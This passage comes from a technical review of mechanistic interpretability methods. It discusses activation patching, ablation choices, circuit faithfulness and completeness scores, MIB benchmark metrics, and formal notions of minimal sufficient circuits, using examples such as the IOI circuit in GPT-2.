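Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how far real components depart from additivity. Write $Y(p, q)$ for the logit difference when the network runs on prompt $p$ but the chosen component takes its activation from prompt $q$. With $x$ as the clean prompt and $x'$ as the corrupted one, the two effects are

$$\text{denoising} = Y(x', x) - Y(x', x')$$

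$$\text{noising} = Y(x, x) - Y(x, x')$$

and noising minus denoising is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(x, x) - Y(x, x') - Y(x', x) + Y(x', x')$$

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. It is 1 for an input of the AND gate above, −1 for an input of the OR gate, and 2 − 1/2 − 1/2 − 1 = 0 for Khemais's carriers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that three things limit the size of the interaction: how much changing the prompt changes the component's output, how much it changes everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later layers' response curves between those states. If the later layers respond linearly in that range, the interaction is zero.

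Patching in and patching out can rank the same heads very differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small both ways. The correlation between the two rankings (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in a single word, and 0.919 for the indirect object identification (IOI) task when the corrupted prompt swaps the names. It fell to 0.509 for IOI when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, and to 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 medium.

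Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the prompts, but symmetry probably contributes too. When the corrupted prompt is itself a valid example of the task, noising one pair of prompts is the same computation as denoising the pair with its labels exchanged. Exchanging the labels changes the sign of the interaction but not its size. If a dataset contained every pair in both orders, the interactions would cancel exactly, and noising and denoising would have identical average effects, however large the interactions on individual prompts. A high correlation on name-swapped prompts is therefore weak evidence that components act independently.

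With the unrelated-name prompts, which don't have this symmetry, each patching direction misses a different part of the IOI circuit. One name mover, head 9 in layer 9, had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.58. Its noising effect, measured with the rest of the network running on the clean prompt, was only 0.29, which ranked 12th. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising.

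The circuit's nine heads that detect the repeated name, or supply information for detecting it, show the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 under noising. Under denoising only one did, in 19th place, and the lowest ranked 139th. Their output is useful only if later heads can act on it. A prompt with three different names has no repetition to act on, so restoring one of these heads does almost nothing.

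These results are consistent with AND and OR gates, but the sign of the interaction does not reliably identify the gate. A negative interaction suggests an OR gate, and the most likely partners for the four backup heads are the name movers. Removing the name movers should then make the backup heads matter more, but it made almost no difference for three of the four. Other backup heads did matter more after the removal. One of them had an effect of 0.05 in the normal model and 0.31 after the removal, although its interaction score was close to zero.

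The negative heads, which lower the model's preference for the right name, have a positive interaction, like the heads that detect the repetition. But they are not part of an AND gate that produces the right answer. Their harmful effect depends on the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Removing one S-inhibition head cut each negative head's harmful effect by about half. Each head's score combines its relations with all the other heads, so very different relations can give the same score. To find out which components a head depends on, researchers still have to intervene on pairs or groups.

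Models with known algorithms may give a misleading impression of how common the problem is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 small transformers compiled from written programs. Researchers often use this type of model to evaluate circuit searches, but in 99 of the 129, every interaction was practically zero. A search method can do well on such models without handling the interactions that real language models contain.

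### How the replacement value changes the result

Noising replaces an activation with its value on one corrupted prompt, whereas zero ablation replaces it with zero and mean ablation with its average over a dataset. The choice of replacement can change whether a component appears to matter, even when components don't interact. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge during reasoning training, explains that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

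The additive model shows how much this matters. Suppose a single carrier with weight 1 has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the dataset. The average squared change in the score is then

| Replacement | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Zero | $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ |
| The carrier's mean | $\sigma^2$ |
| Its value on another random input | $2\sigma^2$ |

Zero ablation exaggerates the importance of a component with a large constant output. Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation because it removes the right value and inserts a wrong one. Zeroing does more damage than resampling when the squared mean of the component's output is larger than its variance, and less when it is smaller.

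All these replacements also fit on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues used to study self-repair. The scale runs from 1 (the component's normal value) through 0 (the midpoint) to −1 (its value on an input with the opposite answer), and they call a position on it a dose. The dose from zero or mean ablation depends on the data and can differ from prompt to prompt.

In the two-carrier example, the midpoint between 1 and −1/2 is 1/4. Zeroing a carrier on $x_A$ overshoots the midpoint and gives a dose of −1/3. On $x_B$ it stops short and gives a dose of +1/3, which leaves a third of the original signal. Comparing the two results therefore means comparing interventions of different strengths. Replacing the carrier with the midpoint gives a dose of 0 on both inputs, with scores of 1.25 on $x_A$ and −0.25 on $x_B$. None of these ablations flips a decision. The only single-carrier intervention that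 does is the full swap into $x_B$.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a way to choose the replacement value used in ablation. They argue that ablation does damage by deleting the information a component carried about the input, and can do further damage by "spoofing" later layers with information that is false or that conflicts with the rest of the network. Only the loss from deletion measures what the component contributed.

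Any replacement that ignores the current input deletes all of the component's information about that input. If one such replacement does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore replace the component with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the normal model's output, $M_a(X)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, gives the constant $a$.

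On IOI, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this account, most of the damage measured by the standard methods comes from spoofing. The choice of ablation method also affected how the components ranked. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from patching in activations from a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

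Optimal ablation is a good way to measure how well the network could do the task if a component's output were the same on every prompt, but it can miss components that the network needs. A component that already has the same output on every prompt in the dataset scores zero, because the best constant is its usual value, even though the network might fail badly without that value. Mean ablation has the same limitation, so researchers who want to know whether the network relies on a constant signal need zero ablation or a more varied dataset.

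The replacement value matters less when a researcher compares components that have all been damaged in the same way, because harm that affects both sides of the comparison partly cancels. This may be why Li and Subramani, who compared circuits with one another and with random groups, reached the same conclusions with zeros and means. The replacement value matters more for a claim that one particular component is necessary, because there is no comparison to cancel the harm.

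### How the corrupted prompt affects denoising

In denoising, the component receives its clean value but the rest of the network runs on the corrupted prompt, so the corruption method also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, swapping a key word for a similar one and adding random noise to the word's vector. In GPT-2 XL, they restored groups of five MLP layers while the model completed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. With random noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as earlier research had found. Swapping words produced a much less visible peak, between a fifth and a half as high.

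On IOI, the two methods detected different heads. Random noise revealed one of the two duplicate token heads that word swapping had missed. But it also made a third head, which Zhang and Nanda call a "fuzzy" duplicate token head, appear to harm performance. That head normally helps by attending to the earlier mention of the repeated name, and under noise this attention largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise puts the network into states it never enters in ordinary use, and they recommend swapping words. Their evidence supports that advice for IOI, though they don't claim that the peak in the factual task is an illusion.

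### Wrong content and missing content

For Li and Janson, the extra damage from a misleading replacement is an error in the measurement. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, use it as evidence of what a component carries. They intervene on each component twice, once by swapping in its output from another prompt and once by setting it to zero. For each intervention they compute the average squared change in the logit difference $Y$, divided by twice the variance of $Y$, and then take the difference:

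$$\delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2] - \mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

If $\delta$ is positive, wrong content does more damage than no content, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the component transports information that the task uses. If $\delta$ is negative, the component matters more because later computation degrades without it than because of the information it transports. They choose the other prompt from the ten closest matches in logit difference and in how much each layer contributes to the output, so that the swapped activation isn't highly unusual.

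Guo and colleagues tested the attention and MLP parts of all 12 layers of GPT-2 small on factual prompts, intervening only at the final position. Of these 24 parts, the first MLP ranked first by the new method, but 9th by zero ablation and 11th by its direct contribution to the output. Swapping its output did 2.3 times as much damage as zeroing it. In one example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When the first MLP's output was replaced with its output from a prompt about where the Cologne Carnival takes place, "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions.

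To find out what information this MLP carries, Guo and colleagues varied the prompt that supplied the swapped output. The swap score was 0.214 when both the subject and the relation differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed (for example, when both prompts asked for someone's citizenship). So at this position, the MLP mainly carries information about what kind of fact the prompt asks for. The attention heads in the tenth layer showed the opposite pattern, with their score falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when only the relation differed.

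There is good evidence that later layers use this information. When Guo and colleagues swapped the first MLP's output, holding the late attention and MLP layers at their clean values undid 82% of the swap's effect. Most of the damage therefore passes through the later layers rather than travelling directly along the residual stream to the output. The result also does not depend on using zeros, since $\delta$ stayed positive when they used the mean instead.

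A component can have a positive $\delta$ without being necessary. If several components carry the same information, zeroing one of them may do little harm, while giving it false information creates a conflict with the others. The swap shows that later layers respond to what the component writes, and zeroing it shows how well the model performs without it. Spoofing interferes with measuring the loss from missing information, but it is useful for finding out what information the component can pass on.

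A component's role depends on the task. On IOI, $\delta$ was negative for the first MLP and strongly positive for the attention heads in the tenth and eleventh layers, where the name movers are. Swapping the first MLP's output left the right name largely intact, while swapping the output of the tenth layer's heads brought in names from the other prompt.

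## What do faithfulness and completeness scores measure?

A set of components can have a far larger or smaller effect than the sum of its members' separate effects, so researchers who propose a circuit have to score it as a whole. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, running alone, matches the full network. Completeness measures whether the circuit leaves out parts that the network also uses. Researchers compute completeness in two ways, and a circuit can pass one and fail the other.

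### Three criteria for the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for their IOI circuit. All three use $F(C)$, the average logit difference after mean-ablating every attention head outside the circuit $C$. $M$ is the full model, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with a set of heads $K$ also ablated.

A circuit is faithful if the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, which gives the 87% mentioned earlier. "Alone" has a limited meaning here, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% therefore describes what 26 heads can do with the help of intact MLPs.

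A faithful circuit can still be half of the explanation. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and combines their results with OR. Either one alone is perfectly faithful, but the model uses both. Their completeness criterion therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when a researcher damages both in the same way. They measure the difference with an incompleteness score,

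$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

which has to stay low whichever of the circuit's heads make up $K$. If a researcher proposes only $C_1$ and then knocks out all of it, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model carries on with $C_2$. The score is large, which exposes the omission.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), and subsets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and the classes gave small scores. The greedy search found subsets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the subsets had in common.

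The minimality criterion guards against useless heads. For every head $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. If the circuit contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing a head from $C_1$ changes nothing until the researcher has also removed $C_2$. Every head in the IOI circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value for some choice of $K$. That is a weak requirement, since the researcher can pick a favorable $K$ for each head, and it doesn't rule out a smaller circuit that works equally well. Stronger kinds of minimality do.

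Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup name movers or the negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so by faithfulness alone it would be the better explanation. But it was less complete, because the model kept working much better than the circuit when random subsets or whole classes of heads were knocked out of both. The greedy search, however, found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits. The evidence that the larger circuit is more complete therefore comes from the milder tests, and neither circuit meets the completeness criterion, which must hold for every subset.

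### Removing the whole circuit

Later work mostly uses a simpler form of completeness. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They put faithfulness on a scale from the fully ablated network to the intact one:

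$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average task score with everything outside $C$ mean-ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated network.

Completeness is the same formula applied to everything except the circuit:

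$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The ideal completeness score is 0, which means that the rest of the network contributes nothing to the task once the circuit is removed. The name is misleading, since a high score indicates an incomplete circuit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report one minus this score, which they call "kill", so that higher is better.

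Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Fewer than 100 nodes (autoencoder features, plus error terms for what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct) accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Ablating only a few of the nodes eliminated the model's performance. Marks and colleagues left the earliest layers intact when computing these scores, because components there tend to respond to specific words and the test sentences did not always contain the words used to find the circuit.

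A circuit small enough for people to interpret can have a much lower faithfulness score. One circuit, for agreement across a relative clause ("the athlete that the managers like"), was cut down to 86 nodes so that each could be labeled, and its faithfulness was 0.21.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same two scores on the same task in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons came close to the ideal on both scores. This differs from the earlier neuron result partly because the papers define neurons differently. Marks and colleagues counted each coordinate of an MLP's output as a neuron, while Arora and colleagues used the units inside the MLP, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

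### Half of an OR and half of an AND

A network with two parts, A and B, shows why one score is not enough. Suppose each part has the value 1 normally and 0 when ablated, and the network's output is the task score. A researcher finds only A and proposes it as the whole circuit.

If the network combines the parts with OR, A alone gives 1, so faithfulness is 1. Removing A leaves B, which also gives 1, so completeness is 1, the worst value. If the network uses AND, A alone gives 0 and so does B alone. Faithfulness is 0, the worst value, but completeness is also 0, the best value.

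| How the network combines A and B | Faithfulness of A (ideal 1) | Completeness of A, removal form (ideal 0) | Largest incompleteness of A, knockout form (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A researcher who reports only one of the two scores can accept an incomplete circuit. If either of two components can produce the behavior alone (an OR), a circuit containing just one of them will still score well on faithfulness. If the behavior needs both components (an AND), removing just one will stop it, so a circuit containing only that one will still do well on the removal score.

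The bottom row illustrates a general rule. If the contributions of the circuit and the rest of the network add up, faithfulness and completeness sum to 1, and measuring both gives no more information than measuring one. A sum above 1 means that the circuit and the rest can partly stand in for each other, while a sum below 1 means that they depend on each other. Looking at the sum as well as each score helps distinguish a circuit that lacks a backup from one that lacks a component it needs.

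A circuit can also pass the removal test just by including a component that the network needs for every task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore compute a "net" score, which subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks from the damage it does to the circuit's own task. On four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the circuits found by one standard search method did about as much damage as removing the best competitors' circuits. But on three tasks the method's net score was negative, meaning that removing the circuit hurt other tasks more, on average, than its own.

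### How the two forms of completeness differ

The knockout form includes both of the other scores as special cases. When $K$ is empty, nothing extra is ablated and the incompleteness score is the faithfulness gap. When $K$ is the whole circuit, the score becomes $|F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|$, which is the removal form before normalization. A circuit that passes for every $K$ must therefore be faithful, and ablating it must lower the network's performance to about the level reached when everything is ablated.

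The remaining subsets catch something that the two end points can miss. Suppose the network computes

$$(A \text{ OR } A') \text{ AND } B$$

where $A'$ is a backup for $A$. A researcher proposes the circuit $\{A, B\}$. It works alone, so faithfulness is 1. Removing it leaves only $A'$, which can do nothing without $B$, so completeness is 0. Both normalized scores are perfect, and yet the circuit omits the backup. Knocking out only $A$ reveals the omission, because the network switches to $A'$ and still works while the circuit fails.

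The simpler IOI circuit, which omits the backup name movers, has much the same structure. The backups can replace the name movers, but they too need the S-inhibition heads to steer them away from the repeated name. Removing the whole circuit also removes the S-inhibition heads, so this test would probably not reveal that the backups are missing from the circuit. Wang and colleagues found the omission by knocking out only part of the circuit.

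The removal form is more practical because it needs only one more ablation, whereas the knockout form needs a search too large to finish. A sensible compromise is to compute the removal score and also knock out each group of components that seems to perform one function.

### The score depends on the ablation

Both scores depend on how the researcher disables the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues showed this in 2024 for the IOI circuit. Faithfulness was lower when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated heads at every position in the prompt instead of only at the positions outside the circuit. It was higher when they averaged over more reference prompts. They also found that no two of seven earlier studies of circuits and components had used the same procedure.

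*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence, with the same 26-head circuit scoring 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with optimal ablation (constants chosen to do the least damage) and 0.644 with resampling. Some of the drop under resampling probably comes from spoofing rather than from anything missing in the circuit, because the ablated heads then carry names from another prompt.

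The dependence also affects tests of search methods against a known circuit. Miller and colleagues used resampling in three automatic searches on two compiled transformers, including the one described earlier that computes the proportion of "x" characters. All three searches recovered the true circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues also defined it by resampling. The searches had seemed to miss part of the circuit under earlier researchers' definition, which used zero ablation.

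Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim. A circuit that specifies connections should be tested by ablating connections, and one that specifies token positions by ablating at those positions. The original test of the IOI circuit ablated whole heads, although the circuit also specifies connections. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the specified positions, the circuit's median score was well over 100%.

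### Scores above 1

A circuit can outperform the full model if it leaves out components that lower the model's performance on the task. Suppose some heads add a total of 4 to the logit difference and others subtract a total of 1, so the full model scores 3. A circuit with only the helpful heads scores 4, so its faithfulness is 4/3, or about 1.33. It would describe the model more accurately if it included the heads that subtract 1, even though it would then do the task less well.

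Omitting components that have opposite effects can also cancel out. The simpler IOI circuit leaves out the negative heads, which lower the logit difference, and the backup name movers, which together raise it slightly even in the undamaged model. This may be part of why the circuit's logit difference came so close to the model's.

Whether an overshoot counts for or against a circuit depends on how the scores are summarized. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025 to compare circuit searches on common tasks, has two summaries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For each task and model, a competitor submits either circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's connections, or a ranking from which the organizers can build them. The organizers replace the activations outside each circuit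 with those from a counterfactual prompt, compute faithfulness and plot it against circuit size.

- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under this curve. Higher is better, so a circuit gains by overshooting.
- CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best, and a circuit loses by overshooting as much as by falling short.

CPR and CMD favor different circuits. On IOI in Gemma-2, a standard gradient-based method scored 3.20 on CPR and 0.04 on CMD. The same set of circuits could not have achieved both scores, because an average faithfulness (CPR) of 3.20 implies an average distance from 1 (CMD) of at least 2.2. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a competing team explains that connections that lower the task score also lower CPR, so for CPR it kept connections that consistently helped. For CMD, it filled a fixed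 proportion of each circuit with helpful connections and the rest with the connections that had the largest effects, whether helpful or harmful.

Arad and colleagues suggest that CPR is more useful for finding components that make the model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does. That seems right, and it means only CMD measures faithfulness in the usual sense. Neither includes a removal test, so MIB measures only sufficiency, and a circuit that omits every backup can score well.

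### Where the MIB results stand

By November 2025, CMD scores on the easier MIB tasks had little room left to improve. The best entry for each model scored 0.03 or lower on IOI and 0.18 or lower on every other task, while random circuits scored around 0.7. The best CPR scores were far above 1. A method that averages the rankings of four others scored 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small.

By September 2026, MAttr, the method described in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6. This is presumably a CPR, since the best possible CMD is zero. If so, the leading circuits favor the right answer several times as strongly as the models they are meant to explain.

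In October 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published circuits with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, with one minus CMD totalling 9.1 over the twelve cases, compared with 1.0 for MAttr. MAttr's average CMD was therefore about 0.9, which is worse than random circuits got in the 2025 competition, although the two results come from different test data and may not be directly comparable. The contrast is partly due to the methods' different aims, since circuits that do well on CPR can be expected to do badly on CMD.

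A leaderboard that scored removal could rank a different method first. MAttr searches for circuits by ablating everything else, while JuntaLearner ablates the circuit itself. Separate experiments compared them on fifteen cases, with scoring that gave more weight to small circuits and no credit for overshoot. MAttr did better than JuntaLearner's default settings on faithfulness in eight cases, and JuntaLearner did better on removal in twelve.

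Both MIB summaries also give most of their weight to large circuits. Sizes up to 10% of the network, where a circuit might be small enough to understand, take up only a tenth of the horizontal axis. In an example from subject-verb agreement by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one ranking recovered the behavior with very small circuits, while a second recovered nothing until the circuit reached about 1% of the network, then overshot. The second ranking had the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD. When the researchers averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale and gave no credit for scores above 1, the first ranking scored higher (0.76 against 0.59). The logarithmic average is more useful to anyone who wants a compact explanation.

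### Averages and single prompts

A faithfulness score is usually an average over prompts, which can be calculated in two ways. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues' method divides the circuit's average by the model's, which gives 100%, since both averages are 2.05. Dividing first and averaging afterwards gives 90% and 500%, or 295% on average. The circuit's result is 0.4 too low on the first prompt and 0.4 too high on the second, so the errors cancel in the first method. The second method exaggerates the error on the second prompt because it divides by 0.1.

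Among the widely varying single-prompt scores that Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit, a few ran to tens of thousands of percent.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so no circuit had to fit several prompts, and faithfulness still varied greatly. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 connections scored 0.27 away from the ideal of 1, while some larger circuits were as much as 80 away. The extreme scores came mainly from prompts where the full model's effect, the denominator of the score, was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

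Wu and colleagues found another cause besides division. When the model's response to a prompt is weak, its most important connections weaken more than the rest. The connections outside the circuit then make up a larger share of the remaining response, so a circuit of the same size misses a larger fraction of it.

This explains the extreme values convincingly, but whether the gap is "harmless" depends on what the researcher wants to know. When the model's logits for the competing answers are nearly equal, a small gap can change the answer, so a circuit can be close to the model in logits on such prompts and still often give a different answer.

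Researchers can avoid the division problem by dropping these prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* discards pairs of prompts that the model gets wrong and pairs whose margin (the denominator of the score) is 0.5 or less, then averages the scores of the remaining pairs. The first filter alone removed about half of the pairs. Discarding the model's failures is standard practice, and it means the score measures only how the circuit behaves when the model succeeds.

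### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Other researchers discard the prompts that the model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept them and measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

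The IOI circuits tested came close to doing that. With mean ablation, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on at most 41.7% of those it got wrong. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning are automatic search methods.

| Circuit | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Faithfulness, resampling | Errors reproduced, mean ablation | Errors reproduced, resampling |
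|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

The higher figures under resampling are partly a side effect of worse performance. The 26-head circuit reproduced more errors, but its agreement on prompts that the model got right fell to 91.2%. The automatic methods had searched for circuits that match all of the model's output probabilities, including on prompts it gets wrong, so the search objective did not specifically reward correct answers.

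Errors are rare in IOI, but that is at most part of the reason the searches found circuits that reproduce so few of them. When Zhang and colleagues searched for circuits for hard science questions in Gemma-2, 38% of the examples were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Giving errors half of the total weight in an IOI search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on the other prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

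Another explanation is that the model tends to choose its wrong answers by narrow margins, so any small disturbance can change them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with right answers chosen by equally narrow margins. The gap disappeared for the science questions in Llama 3.1, where one circuit reproduced 54.9% of the errors and 46.7% of the equally close right answers. For IOI the gap remained in every setting, so those circuits must lack something that specifically produces the errors.

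Zhang and colleagues added heads back to the 26-head circuit at particular positions in the prompt. On 26,000 new prompts, 63 additions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on prompts that the model got right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same structure, the circuit reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors. Because the model makes so few errors, the chosen additions increased the circuit's overall agreement with the model by only 31 prompts, so an overall agreement score would have barely reflected the improvement.

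Many of the recovered errors depended on which object was being given. In a prompt that ends "gave a bone to", information about the bone reaches the S-inhibition heads and changes how strongly they steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what they would read from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 recovered errors. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, which is good evidence that the object influences the answer through these heads.

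The object doesn't affect who receives it, so a circuit that explains only how GPT-2 small solves the task need not include the object's influence on the model's answers. A circuit that explains those answers must include this influence, even though it makes the circuit worse at the task.

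## What is a minimal sufficient set, and can one be found?

The whole network is always a sufficient circuit for its own behavior, since leaving every component running changes nothing. A sufficient circuit is informative only if it leaves out much of the network, so researchers look for the smallest one that still works. But "smallest" has several meanings. For example, removing any single component can break a circuit that is still five times larger than the smallest sufficient one.

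"Sufficient" here means sufficient in isolation unless stated otherwise. In practice the test needs a cutoff, such as a logit difference within a fixed distance of the full model's.

### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four kinds of minimality, from weakest to strongest. A sufficient set is:

- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal breaks the behavior;
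- locally minimal if removing any single component breaks the behavior;
- subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks the behavior, so that no smaller sufficient set lies inside it;
- cardinally minimal if no sufficient set anywhere in the network has fewer components.

Their example is a toy network with two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes. The network combines the nodes with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal bits cancel.

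| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ |
| $v_6$ | $x_2$ XOR $x_2$, which is always 0 |

In the full network, $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and $v_6$ adds nothing, so the output is $x_2$. Ablating a node sets it to 0, which drops it from the XOR. A set of nodes is sufficient if the XOR of its members equals $x_2$ on every input. Of the 64 possible sets, 16 are sufficient.

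The full network is quasi-minimal, because removing $v_1$ breaks it, but it is not locally minimal, because it still works without $v_6$. The remaining five nodes, $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$, are locally minimal. $v_1$ supplies $x_2$ and the other four cancel in pairs, so removing any single node changes the output. The set is not subset-minimal, because removing those four together leaves $v_1$, which works alone. Hadad and colleagues present this five-node set as an example of quasi-minimality, but it also meets their stricter local definition.

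The subset-minimal sets are $\{v_1\}$, $\{v_2, v_4\}$, $\{v_2, v_5\}$, $\{v_3, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$. The pairs work because $x_1$ XOR ($x_1$ XOR $x_2$) equals $x_2$. Only $\{v_1\}$ is cardinally minimal. The minimality score that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit matches none of the four definitions, because the researcher can remove other heads before testing each one.

### Needed in this network, or in every sufficient set

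The five subset-minimal sets have no node in common, so no node belongs to every sufficient set. Yet ablating $v_1$ alone breaks the full network, because the other nodes cancel out and the output is always 0. Ablating any one of $v_2$ to $v_5$ breaks it too. Without $v_2$, for example, nothing cancels $v_3$, and the output becomes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$.

A component can therefore be "necessary" in two senses. It may be needed in the network as it stands, so that ablating it alone breaks the behavior. Or it may belong to every sufficient set, so that no part of the network could produce the behavior without it. Ordinary ablation tests only for the first sense. In the XOR network, five of the six nodes pass that test, but none of them belongs to every sufficient set.

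Self-repair makes ablation understate what a component contributes, while cancellation can make a component look indispensable even when the network contains a complete solution without it. The network needs $v_2$ only because $v_3$ is there. A transformer could have the same problem if one component's main effect is to cancel another's output, which is plausible given that Patrawala and colleagues found layers that partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. Ablating the canceling component would leave the other's output uncorrected, so the behavior might fail even though a circuit without either would work.

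### Pruning one part at a time

Many circuit searches use some form of greedy pruning. They start with the whole network, go through the components in a fixed order, and remove each one if the behavior persists without it.

On the XOR network, greedy pruning removes $v_6$ and then gets stuck. Every other single removal breaks the output, whatever the order, so the search returns five nodes when one would do. Hadad and colleagues give a similar example with ordinary neurons. For inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, the network computes

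$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x = x$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Removing the first term gives 0, removing the second gives $2x$, and removing the third gives 0. The search therefore keeps all three, although the third is sufficient alone. Adding more canceling pairs makes the result as oversized as one likes.

Greedy pruning reaches a subset-minimal set if the test for sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Suppose the search ended with a set $C$ that contained a smaller sufficient set $C'$, and pick a component of $C$ that is not in $C'$. When the search tested removing that component, everything in $C'$ was still present, so the remaining set was sufficient by monotonicity. The search would therefore have removed the component, which contradicts its being in $C$.

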